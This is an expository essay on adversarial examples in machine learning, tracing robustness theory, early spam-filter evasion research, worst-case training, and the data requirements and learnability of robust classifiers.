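This theorem shows that a robust classifier generalizes. The networks of 2013 generalized without being robust, which the theorem allows. It would also have been hard to apply to them. With m = 30,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is below 0.1 only if there are at most 212 cells, but dividing each pixel's brightness range in an MNIST digit into a dark half and a bright half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) reduces the dependence on the number of cells, K, but the implication is still from robustness to generalization.

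Xu and Mannor also proved that generalization is equivalent to a weaker form of robustness, and their abstract concludes that robustness is "a fundamental property for learning algorithms to work". This weaker property concerns the average loss on a whole test sample. That average must stay close to the training loss, or below it, for a collection of samples whose probability approaches 1 as the samples grow. Samples made up of adversarial images can lie outside the collection, so the equivalence does not imply that an accurate network must resist small changes, though a reader in 2010 could have read it that way. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model that generalizes well need not come from a robust algorithm.

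### A reading group meets the result

Cosma Shalizi presented the 2013 paper to a statistical machine learning reading group at Carnegie Mellon University on 13 November 2014. His *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, posted in 2019, records how people who knew the theory reacted.

Ryan Tibshirani suggested that stability might be involved, since changing one training image of a dog must really change the learned function. Shalizi asked whether stability wasn't about the risk (another name for the standard error) rather than the classifier as a function. The risk is an average over inputs, so it can stay steady while the function changes a lot. This exchange prompted Azizyan's remark about classifiers that are wrong on a dense set.

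Bousquet and Elisseeff define error stability, which limits only the change in the risk, as Shalizi said, and uniform stability, which limits the change in the loss at every input. But both definitions compare classifiers trained on different data, so neither would have explained why the altered images were misclassified.

Shalizi was not persuaded by the Lipschitz bounds in the 2013 paper either, because they describe the network as a whole and not its behaviour near a particular image. One of his own suggestions, headed "be careful what you wish for", was that training rewards a network for its answers on a finite set of images with big gaps around each of them. Nothing in that goal concerns continuity at small scales, so the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do". In his notes, he supports this by saying that the number of images, ten million, is far below the dimension d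 of the input space. That is wrong for images of the usual size, where d is in the hundreds of thousands at most. The gaps exist anyway, because the number of cells needed to fill the space grows exponentially with d.

He also wondered whether adding noise to every image each time it is used in training would close the gaps. A month later, Goodfellow and colleagues published results from training with noise, which suggest that it would not.

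### A failed theory or an unasked question?

There is good evidence that the founders of the theory left such errors out knowingly. Valiant introduced the distribution to describe how often examples "occur in nature", and allowed the learned rule to be wrong on a small fraction of them. Kearns and Li explain that a classifier may "ignore" examples that are very unlikely to come up in training, because they add negligibly to the error. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that the theory settles for approximate correctness because an exactly correct learner might have to see every possible input, just to rule out very rare "corner cases". He compares a learner to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah, but may find that knowledge of no use in a rain forest. On this reading, researchers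 proved the guarantees they intended to prove, and robust error was a separate question.

The case for calling it a failure rests on what the theory was for. Valiant hoped for models that would help explain human learning as well as guide the design of machines, and Servedio introduces PAC learning with a child who learns to recognize dogs from a picture book. A child who knows what a dog looks like does not call it an ostrich after a change nobody can see. So even though every theorem is correct, a definition by which AlexNet has learned the concept "dog" seems to miss part of what we mean by learning it.

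The need to tolerate rare errors doesn't fully explain why the standard guarantees didn't cover adversarial examples. Robust error tolerates rare errors too, because the original inputs are still drawn at random. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) cites several papers from 2018 and 2019 that applied classical uniform convergence arguments to robust error. Learning theorists could have defined robust error decades earlier, although answering the questions it raises has turned out to be much harder.

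The theorems did not cover adversarial examples, but the discovery still surprised people because they had assumed that a good network classifies nearly identical pictures the same way. Szegedy and colleagues call this a smoothness assumption and say that it usually holds in computer vision, because a tiny change does not normally alter what a picture shows.

That reason concerns the pictures and their true labels, and none of the guarantees above implied that a trained network's answers would be equally smooth. People had informally inferred this smoothness from high accuracy on unaltered images, but a network can achieve that accuracy without giving smooth answers.

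## Had anyone studied this problem before 2013?

Yes, by 2004 researchers had begun to analyse mathematically how spammers altered their emails to get past learned filters. A smaller group of learning theorists trained classifiers to withstand worst-case changes to test inputs, and in 2008 two of them proved a generalization guarantee for such classifiers. But nobody predicted that an accurate image classifier would fail after changes too small to see.

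### Spam filters and their opponents

A simple spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and blocks the email if the total is above zero. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a conference talk, works through an attack on a filter with these weights:

| start | bang | portfolio | winner | year | university | campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −4 |

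A spam email about shares contains the first five words, so it scores 6 and the filter blocks it. The spammer changes two words to "St4rt" and "b4ng", which the filter doesn't recognize, and the score drops to 3. Adding "campus" brings it to −1, and the email gets through. A spammer who knows the weights can get through with two changes instead of three by adding "campus" and "university", which gives 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 and leaves the sales pitch unchanged.

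This is the same attack on linear classifiers as in the linear explanation, except that the adversary may change only a few words instead of changing every pixel slightly. The adversary therefore picks the words with the largest effect rather than using all the weights.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated classification as a game between the classifier and an adversary. They observed that nearly all learning algorithms assume the data don't depend on what the classifier does. Methods for data that drift over time don't solve this, because spammers change their messages in response to the filter. In the main experiment, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam that gets through and loses one unit per added word, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. The filter is naive Bayes, a linear method that was then standard for spam.

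The standard filter missed 94 of 481 unaltered spam emails, and all 481 when the spammer could add words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates, for each incoming email, the probability that a spammer using the best strategy made it by altering another spam email. When the spammer could add words, this filter missed 93 spam emails and blocked none of the 2,412 legitimate ones. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the standard filter missed 408 and the new one 164. The new filter relies on the spammer behaving as expected. When both sides kept adapting, its performance alternated between two levels.

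The spammer in this game knows the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and can only send further emails to see what happens to them. The cost of an email measures how far it departs from the spam that the attacker would ideally send. They proved two results about linear filters:

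- If the features are continuous and the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, the attacker can find an accepted email whose cost is within any chosen factor above 1 of the minimum.
- If each feature records only whether a word is present, and all changes cost the same, the attacker can get within a factor of 2.

In both cases the number of test emails grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length needed to describe the filter and the two starting emails. The method for word features begins with the accepted email and keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still accepts the result. When no such step is left, the email has at most twice as many changes as necessary. The method works even though deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete.

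Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, disguising a message took a median of 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against a maximum entropy model, another linear method. Finding those changes took a median of 261,000 test emails for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, but using a list of 1,000 common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures exclude runs in which the search never found a word that changed the filter's classification, which made up 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

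They also contrasted their question with PAC learning. They asked how easily someone can defeat a learned rule, and their definition doesn't involve a distribution. So by 2005, researchers who knew the PAC framework had already described a question it doesn't address.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks in three ways. The attacker may influence the training data or only study the finished classifier. The target may be one particular input or any input. The aim may be to get harmful inputs accepted or to cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Disguising a spam email, for example, is an attack on a finished classifier, meant to get a harmful input accepted. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper expanded from a 2010 talk, Huang, Joseph and colleagues called the subject by that name and described it as an emerging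 field.

### From linear filters to neural networks

Most of this work concerned linear classifiers, and some researchers came to believe that nonlinear ones were safer. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) quotes a 2013 paper by Šrndić and Laskov on detecting malicious PDF files. The strongest attack they could think of got 0.025% of malicious files past an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, but had a 50% success rate against a linear classifier. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

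Biggio's group realized that an attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient shows which changes lower the classifier's score fastest. In September 2013, three months before the paper on AlexNet, Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. If g(x) is the classifier's score for "malicious", the attacker looks for the x′ that minimizes

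g(x′), subject to distance(x′, x) ≤ ρ.

The algorithm takes a small step in the direction that lowers g fastest, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went outside it, and repeats until g stops falling. Biggio and colleagues fixed the maximum distance and looked for the most confident error, because a designer can adjust the threshold slightly to stop an input that only just crosses the boundary. Szegedy and colleagues later looked for the shortest change that produces an error.

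The attack worked on SVMs and on neural networks with one hidden layer. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that fewer than ten added keywords were enough to get a malicious PDF past a linear SVM. The same method made an SVM with a Gaussian kernel mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Biggio and colleagues also came close to explaining why the standard guarantees don't help. They pointed out that gradient descent can lead an attacker to regions where real inputs almost never occur and the classifier's scores are "relatively unconstrained by criteria such as risk minimization". But they treated this as a problem for the attacker, who may be unable to predict the classifier's answer there, so they added a term to the search that favours inputs resembling legitimate ones.

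### Training against worst-case inputs

Other researchers approached the problem from learning theory. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, wanted classifiers that keep working when features disappear after training, for example because a camera's pixels die or spammers stop using certain keywords. They assumed that an adversary could zero out as many as K features of each input.

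Their classifier is linear, with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and score w·x. The standard SVM loss, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). It is zero only if the score favours the right label by at least 1. The most harmful deletion removes the K features that do most for the right label, so the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + s), where s is the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼ·xⱼ.

Training minimizes the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights. This is robust ERM with a different loss and deletions as the perturbation set. Globerson and Roweis showed that this minimization is a quadratic program, which standard software could solve for about a thousand examples with a thousand features.

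They tested the classifier on spam and on pairs of MNIST digits, deleting features at random. It usually lost less accuracy than an ordinary SVM, but random deletions don't measure robust error. They also printed a few digits with the 50 most harmful pixels removed. In one, the deletions made a 5 look as much like a 3 as possible, so the pictures didn't suggest that a harmful change could be invisible.

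Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, added a generalization guarantee. In a simplified version, every feature lies between −1 and 1, and the adversary may delete up to B of the d features. A training example counts as safe if, for every set of k features that the adversary can leave in place, the remaining score favours the right label by at least γk/(d − B), where γ is a margin chosen in advance. Let L be the share of training examples that aren't safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier whose weights lie between −C and C has a robust error of at most

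L + √(2Lβ/(m − 1)) + 2β/(m − 1), where β = ln(m/δ) + d·ln(4(d − B)C/γ).

For a two-label problem with d = 784, m = 60,000, B = 50, C = γ and δ = 0.05, if every training example is safe, the classifier's robust error is at most 21%. So a generalization guarantee for robust error existed five years before anyone attacked AlexNet, but it covered only linear classifiers and deleted features.

Dekel and Shamir also warned that sparse classifiers, which rely on few features, are more exposed. They demonstrated this with data that had 20 ordinary features and two exact copies of the label. An SVM put nearly all its weight on the copies, and when they deleted both, its error rose from zero to 47.7%, close to random guessing. Their own method, in which they had marked the two copies as especially valuable, had an error of 22% after the same deletion. Whether spreading the weight helps depends on the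 perturbation set, however. Spreading the same total weight over more pixels doesn't help against an adversary who can change every pixel by ρ.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, connected worst-case training with ordinary practice. Suppose no linear classifier gets every training example right, and an adversary may shift each training input xᵢ by rᵢ as long as the lengths of all the shifts add up to at most c. Then for every linear classifier with weights w,

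worst-case total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c·‖w‖.

The right-hand side is what an SVM with a penalty on ‖w‖ minimizes, so the two kinds of training produce the same classifier. This is because a shift of length ‖r‖ raises an example's loss by at most ‖w‖·‖r‖, so the total loss can rise by at most c·‖w‖. The adversary reaches this limit by using its whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) notes that this gives the SVM's tuning parameter a new interpretation as the adversary's total budget.

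The shared budget makes this adversary much weaker than an attacker who makes adversarial examples. A real attacker can perturb every input by the full ρ and wants new errors, so pushing a misclassified example further in the wrong direction is useless to them. Xu and colleagues considered separate budgets and rejected them as too conservative. Their theorem therefore doesn't show that a regularized SVM resists adversarial examples, and Biggio's group evaded SVMs in 2013.

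Even so, their reasons for studying the problem closely resemble later descriptions of adversarial examples. They wrote that a vision classifier should "provide a consistent answer if an input image slightly changes", and they mentioned spammers who alter test emails. But they used robustness mainly to explain why SVMs do well on ordinary data, and Xu and Mannor took that direction further in 2010.

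### Who discovered adversarial examples?

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers wrongly date the study of attacks on machine learning to 2014, the year Szegedy and colleagues presented their work at a conference. They trace it to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and point to a 2007 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In October 2025, Biggio was still telling an audience that machine learning security "did not start in 2014", and he described the deep learning result as an independent rediscovery. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) also call the 2014 date a widespread misconception in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

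Biggio and Roli have a stake in this question, but the published record supports their account of the general problem. By the time Szegedy and colleagues published, researchers had studied motivated attackers and worst-case test inputs for nine years, mostly with linear models, and Biggio's group had already used gradients to fool a neural network.

They also have a good claim to have shown transfer first. The September 2013 paper includes an attacker who doesn't know the target classifier or its training data. This attacker collects other data from the same distribution, labelled by the target if possible, trains a substitute classifier on it and attacks the substitute. Biggio and Roli report that the resulting inputs also fooled the target with high probability, and call this the first experiment to show transfer. However, the substitute was the same kind of classifier as the target and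 was meant to imitate it. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks of different sizes that nobody had built to imitate each other.

"Rediscovery" fits less well for the findings that made the December paper famous. Its changes to images were almost invisible, whereas a spam email with "b4ng" in it looks odd to any reader, and Globerson and Roweis's worst deletions made digits look like other digits. Biggio and Roli themselves say that Szegedy and colleagues expected large changes to the object or its background and were surprised to find almost none. Nobody had previously shown that the most accurate image classifiers would fail on almost every image, either. Dalvi's spammer had beaten a filter 481 times out of 481, but that filter already missed a fifth of unaltered spam.

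### Why didn't the earlier work reach deep learning?

Some of the reasons are on record. According to Biggio and Roli, their group was studying how attackers evade detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what networks learn. Some researchers also believed that nonlinear classifiers were safer, which gave them little reason to expect trouble with deep networks. The earlier methods also had limits that their inventors acknowledged. Dalvi and colleagues left classifiers other than naive Bayes to future work. Globerson and Roweis didn't know how to extend their method to kernels, and their limit of about a thousand features ruled out all but tiny colour photographs.

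Separation between research communities can't be the whole explanation. Globerson and Roweis presented their work at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and tested it on the same digits that Szegedy and colleagues later used. Roweis worked in the computer science department at the University of Toronto, where AlexNet was built six years later. The learning theorists also knew about the security work. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009), the longer version of the 2008 paper, cites both Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek, and uses spam as its first example.

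Timing may have mattered more, although this is conjecture. Deep networks became the leading image classifiers only in 2012, so researchers had little more than a year to test them before the discovery. Nobody was known to be attacking them, whereas spammers tried to get past spam filters every day.

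## Does a robust classifier need more training data?

By 2018, adversarial training worked well on training images but much less well on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. By the end of training, the network classified almost all of these photographs correctly even under attack. On test photographs, its standard accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%, the best published figure at the time. On MNIST, the same method gave about 90% robust accuracy, and the training and test results were close.

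The CIFAR-10 network was flexible enough to resist attacks on its 50,000 training photographs, but the resistance didn't carry over to new ones. Most researchers working on defences had assumed that a training set large enough for good standard accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues examined this assumption in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Two Gaussian classes

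In the model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σg.

Here θ is a fixed list of d numbers that the learner doesn't know, g is a list of d independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and σ is the noise level. The length of θ is √d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise level is a small constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions each pixel is mostly noise. For example, if d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5, a single pixel predicts the label correctly only 58% of the time.

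The learner receives one example (x₁, y₁) and uses w = y₁x₁ as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are θ plus noise. For a fresh input x with label y, the score in favour of the right label is

y(w·x) = θ·θ + σ(θ·g₁) + σ(θ·g) + σ²(g₁·g).

Multiplying the noise by 1 or −1 doesn't change its distribution, so we can leave the labels out of the noise terms. The first term is the signal, which equals d, or 10,000. Each of the other terms is a sum of d products with random signs, which mostly cancel. The two middle terms have a typical size of σ√d, or 500, and the last has a typical size of σ²√d, or 2,500. Since σ is proportional to d^(1/4), the last term and the signal both grow in proportion to d. The signal therefore stays larger than the typical noise at any d if the constant in σ is small enough. In the example, the signal is almost four times the typical noise, and the standard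 error is about 0.004%.

As with any linear classifier, an adversary who can change every pixel by up to ρ can lower the score by as much as ρ·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each weight is mostly noise of size σ, and this noise doesn't cancel in a sum of absolute values, so the sum is of order d·σ, or d^(5/4). The largest drop is therefore of order ρ·d^(5/4), which exceeds the signal once ρ is larger than about d^(−1/4). In the example, the absolute weights add up to about 40,700, so ρ = 0.25 is enough to cancel the signal. A change of ρ = 0.5, a tenth of the noise already present in each pixel, fools the classifier on more than 99.99% of inputs.

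A robust classifier exists for this problem. If the weights were exactly θ, the score would be 10,000, give or take 500, and an adversary with ρ = 0.5 could lower it by only 5,000. The learner can get closer to θ by averaging yᵢxᵢ over m examples, which reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√m. The adversary's effect then falls to order ρ·d^(5/4)/√m, which drops below d once m is of order ρ²√d.

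| Training examples | Score before the attack | Drop under attack, ρ = 0.5 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 ± 2,550 | 20,300 | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 10,000 ± 1,220 | 9,800 | about 43% |
| 10 | 10,000 ± 940 | 7,500 | about 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 10,000 ± 500 | 5,000 | practically 0 |

### No algorithm does much better

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can reduce the number of examples that averaging needs by more than a logarithmic factor. In the proof, they draw the entries of θ from the standard normal distribution. After m examples, the best estimate of θ, called μ, is m/(σ² + m) times the average of yᵢxᵢ. Given only the training data, a new input with label 1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred on μ, and one with label −1 follows a distribution of the same shape centred on −μ.

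If every entry of μ is at most ρ in absolute value, the adversary can subtract μ from every input with label 1 and add μ to every input with label −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart, whatever its form and however much computing power went into it. The expected robust error is therefore at least 50%, no better than that of a classifier that always answers 1. The largest entry of μ is typically about √(2·ln d)·√(m/(σ² + m)), so the attack works when m is below order ρ²√d/ln d.

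For a fixed ρ, standard accuracy therefore requires one example, while robust accuracy requires on the order of √d examples, ignoring the logarithmic factor. This describes only how the requirement grows. When d is 10,000, √d is 100, but ten examples were enough in the table, and with the constants in the proof, the lower bound doesn't rule out even a single example for ρ up to 0.5. The gap widens as d increases. If d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example still gives a standard error below 0.01%, but averaging needs about 500 examples to bring the robust error down to 0.4%.

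### Black and white pixels

Robustness can take a lot of data, but it was much easier to get on MNIST. To explain why, Schmidt and colleagues built a second model in which every pixel is 1 or −1, since most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white. Pixel i equals yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4).

With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each pixel agrees with its class 60% of the time. One example is again enough for standard accuracy, because the score for the right label averages 400 with noise of about 100. But the learned weights are all 1 or −1, so an adversary can lower the score by 10,000ρ, which cancels the average score when ρ = 0.04. Even the ideal linear classifier, with weights θ, fails once ρ exceeds about 0.2. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when ρ is of the same order as τ, every method of learning a linear classifier needs about √d examples to produce a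 robust one, again up to a logarithmic factor.

Adding a non-linear step before classification removes the gap. This step replaces each pixel with 1 if it is zero or more and with −1 if it is negative. A change of less than 1 cannot alter a pixel's sign, so the step restores the original image exactly. The robust error then equals the standard error for every ρ below 1, and one example is enough. Two distributions that are equally easy for standard learning can therefore differ by a factor of √d in how much data robust learning requires.

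Schmidt and colleagues tested a prediction of this result on real digits. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed layer that sets faint pixel values to zero. The network then needed far fewer images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robust accuracy then known for ρ = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 a threshold made no significant difference, which fits the theory, because colour photographs have many intermediate shades. The researchers conjecture that many successful defences on MNIST worked by thresholding. If so, those defences depended on the format of the data and on the limit on how much each pixel could change, and an adversary allowed to turn a few pixels from black to white could get past them.

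The same paper has more direct evidence that robustness takes more data. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same standard accuracy. Only SVHN was large enough for both kinds of accuracy to level off, and standard accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy.

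### Unlabelled images

In 2019, several groups independently realized that most of the extra examples don't need labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) both analysed the Gaussian model. Their learner trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, uses it to guess the labels of the rest, and then averages as before. In the example with d = 10,000, a classifier trained on one example mislabels about one input in 23,000, so its guesses are nearly as good as true labels. Uesato and colleagues proved that one labelled example and on the order of ρ²√d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of 1%.

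They also gave a reason to expect the same for real images. A classifier's robust error is at most its standard error plus the share of inputs x for which it labels some member of U(x) differently from x. The second term is usually larger, and it can be measured without labels.

In their main experiment, a network trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images had a robust accuracy of 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their true labels raised it only to 55.5%. Carmon and colleagues found a similar result on SVHN. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when they also used the labels of the added images.

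Both groups then looked for new CIFAR-10 images in 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Carmon and colleagues picked out 500,000 that resembled the ten classes. At ρ = 8/255, the usual radius on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% and standard accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The first 100,000 images produced about half of the gain. Uesato and colleagues, who used a stronger attack, raised robust accuracy from 52.58% to 56.30% with 200,000 images and a much deeper network. With 500,000 images and the original network, it fell to 48.99%, which they attribute to images that didn't belong to any of the ten classes. Irrelevant images can also do harm in theory, since Carmon and colleagues calculated that if only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones.

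### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) used generated images instead of extra photographs. They trained an image generator on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, labeled its output with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on the original and generated images together. Robust accuracy reached 66.10%. The best earlier models had reached 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra photographs.

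This result complicates the claim that the training set was too small. Generated images can't contain information about real photographs beyond what was in the 50,000 originals and the generator's design. If they help this much, the originals must have held more information about robust classification than adversarial training had been extracting. Even very crude images helped. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the images of each class and drew a million extremely blurry pictures. Mixing these with real images raised robust accuracy by up to 0.93 percentage points.

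In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised robust accuracy further with a newer, better generator, also trained only on CIFAR-10. With one million of its images, a moderate-sized network reached a robust accuracy of 63.35%, about the same as with 100 million from the older generator. With 50 million images, a larger network reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% standard accuracy. The generated images also eliminated robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls as adversarial training continues.

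Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for how robust accuracy depended on network size, the number of images and image quality. Guided by these formulas, they trained a network on 500 million images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy. But the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching the robust accuracy they estimate for people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

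The prediction extends far beyond the measured range, but the researchers found a plausible reason for the ceiling. Three of them classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. The three would average 90.46% accuracy on the full test set, assuming people would get all the other images right. The researchers judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Robust error with fixed labels still counts mistakes on these images, although a person would make them too and no amount of training data can remove them.

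### Is the model too simple?

Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that images are not two Gaussian clouds. They regard the simplicity as a strength, because a lower bound for an easy problem also holds for any harder problem that includes it as a special case. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) later proved a similar gap for a more general Gaussian model. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified transformer, the kind of network behind language models. It learns a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. After adversarial training on many Gaussian tasks, it can approach the lowest possible robust error on a new one using only unaltered examples. Under mild conditions, it still needs more examples for robust predictions than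 for standard ones.

But the lower bound applies to images only if they resemble the model in certain ways, such as the noise level. If σ were 1 instead of 5 in the example with d = 10,000, the weights from a single example would already withstand ρ = 0.5, and there would be no gap. The bound also assumes that the learner knows nothing about θ in advance. It limits algorithms that must work for most values of θ, whereas an image classifier only has to work for photographs, and its designers can build in knowledge about them. Schmidt and colleagues mention both ways around their result. Prior knowledge may help explain the success of generated images, since a generator's design contains assumptions about what images look like.

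In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust once there is enough data, without any adversarial training. This did not happen when Carmon and colleagues trained a real network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images. Its standard accuracy was 96.4%, but its robust accuracy was 0%. Robust training on the same images gave 62.5% robust accuracy, so the images contained useful information about robustness that was not learned through ordinary training.

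The model also differs from real networks in how well attacks transfer between classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the shift in their lower bound fools every algorithm trained on the same examples, much as real adversarial examples fool several networks. However, the shift depends on those examples. If two classifiers in the model with d = 10,000 are each trained on a different single example, an attack with ρ = 0.5 that fools the first on almost every input lowers the second's score by only about 800 out of 10,000, which causes hardly any errors. In the split-data test of 2013, by contrast, changes crafted for one network often fooled another trained on separate images.

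In the Gaussian model, a classifier is fragile only because random noise in a small sample affected its weights. The split-data test and the 0% result suggest that real networks also learn weaknesses from patterns that different samples share, and more data of the same kind won't remove those weaknesses unless the training method also changes.

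## Can everything that is learnable be learned robustly?

The PAC framework requires a number of examples that is enough for every distribution, not just for two Gaussian classes. In ordinary learning, such a number exists exactly when the VC dimension v is finite. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers showed that a finite v is also enough when the learner must reach a small robust error, and that the worst-case number of examples is the same as in ordinary learning up to a constant factor. But robust ERM, the obvious method, can fail however much data it has.

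### Half-spaces under attack

The simplest approach is to repeat the classical argument with robust errors in place of ordinary ones, as Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) did in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They defined an adversarial VC dimension, *a*, as the size of the largest set of labelled examples such that, for every subset, the class contains a classifier that the adversary can fool on exactly that subset. If *a* is finite, robust ERM comes within ε of the best robust error in the class after about (*a*·log(*a*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

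Half-spaces, the classifiers that split d-dimensional space with a flat surface, have VC dimension v = d + 1. Schmidt and colleagues had asked whether an adversary raises the number of examples needed to learn them. Cullina and colleagues proved that it doesn't by showing that the adversarial VC dimension, a, is also d + 1.

To prove this, let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier's score be w·x − b. An adversary who can change every pixel by up to ρ can move the score by up to ρ·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). We can rescale w and b so that the sum in brackets is 1 without changing the classifier's predictions. The classifier then withstands the attack on an example if y(w·x − b) is greater than ρ.

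For n examples, the n values yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) depend linearly on the d + 1 numbers in w and b, so they lie in a subspace of at most d + 1 dimensions. If n is larger than d + 1, some non-zero list u of n numbers is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries add up to zero or more. If a classifier withstood the attack on exactly those examples where uᵢ is positive, then no term in the sum of uᵢ·(yᵢ(w·xᵢ − b) − ρ) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so the sum would be positive. But the sum equals −ρ·(u₁ + … + uₙ), which is zero or less. So no classifier in the class can produce this pattern, and a is at most d + 1.

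For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a is therefore 150,529 whether ρ is zero or large. If the adversary may change k of the pixels without limit, a falls below v, to d + 1 − k, because a useful classifier must ignore those pixels.

For other classes, a can be larger than v. One such class is defined on the points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, and each of its classifiers gives label 1 to a single point and 0 to all others. This class has v = 1, since no classifier gives label 1 to two points. But if the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 1, a is at least 2, as two examples with label 0, at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), show. The adversary can fool the classifier that gives label 1 to (0, 0) on both examples, the one for (0, 1) only on the first, the one for (1, 0) only on the second, and the one for (1, 1) on neither, so all four patterns occur. In d dimensions, the same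 idea makes a at least d, while v remains 1.

A large a weakens the guarantee for robust ERM, but does not by itself show that robust ERM fails.

### A class that robust ERM cannot learn

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) built a class with VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it receives.

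The smallest version of the construction has three photographs, A, B and C, all with label 1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The class contains three classifiers, each of which outputs 1 everywhere except at a single point, where it outputs 0. That point is within ρ of A for the first classifier, within ρ of B for the second and within ρ of C for the third. The distribution puts probability 1/2 on each of two photographs, and the learner isn't told which two. If they are A and B, the third classifier is perfectly robust.

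Suppose the learner's only training example is A. The learner can rule out the first classifier but has no reason to prefer the second to the third. A wrong choice gives a robust error of 50%, so the expected robust error is 25%.

The general version has 3m photographs, and the distribution uses 2m of them. Each classifier has blind spots near m of the photographs, and no two classifiers share a blind spot. After m training examples, the learner has seen at most m of the 2m photographs in use, but it must still output a classifier with m blind spots. Even if all of them are near photographs it hasn't seen, each has at least a 50% chance of being near one in use, so the expected robust error is still at least 25%.

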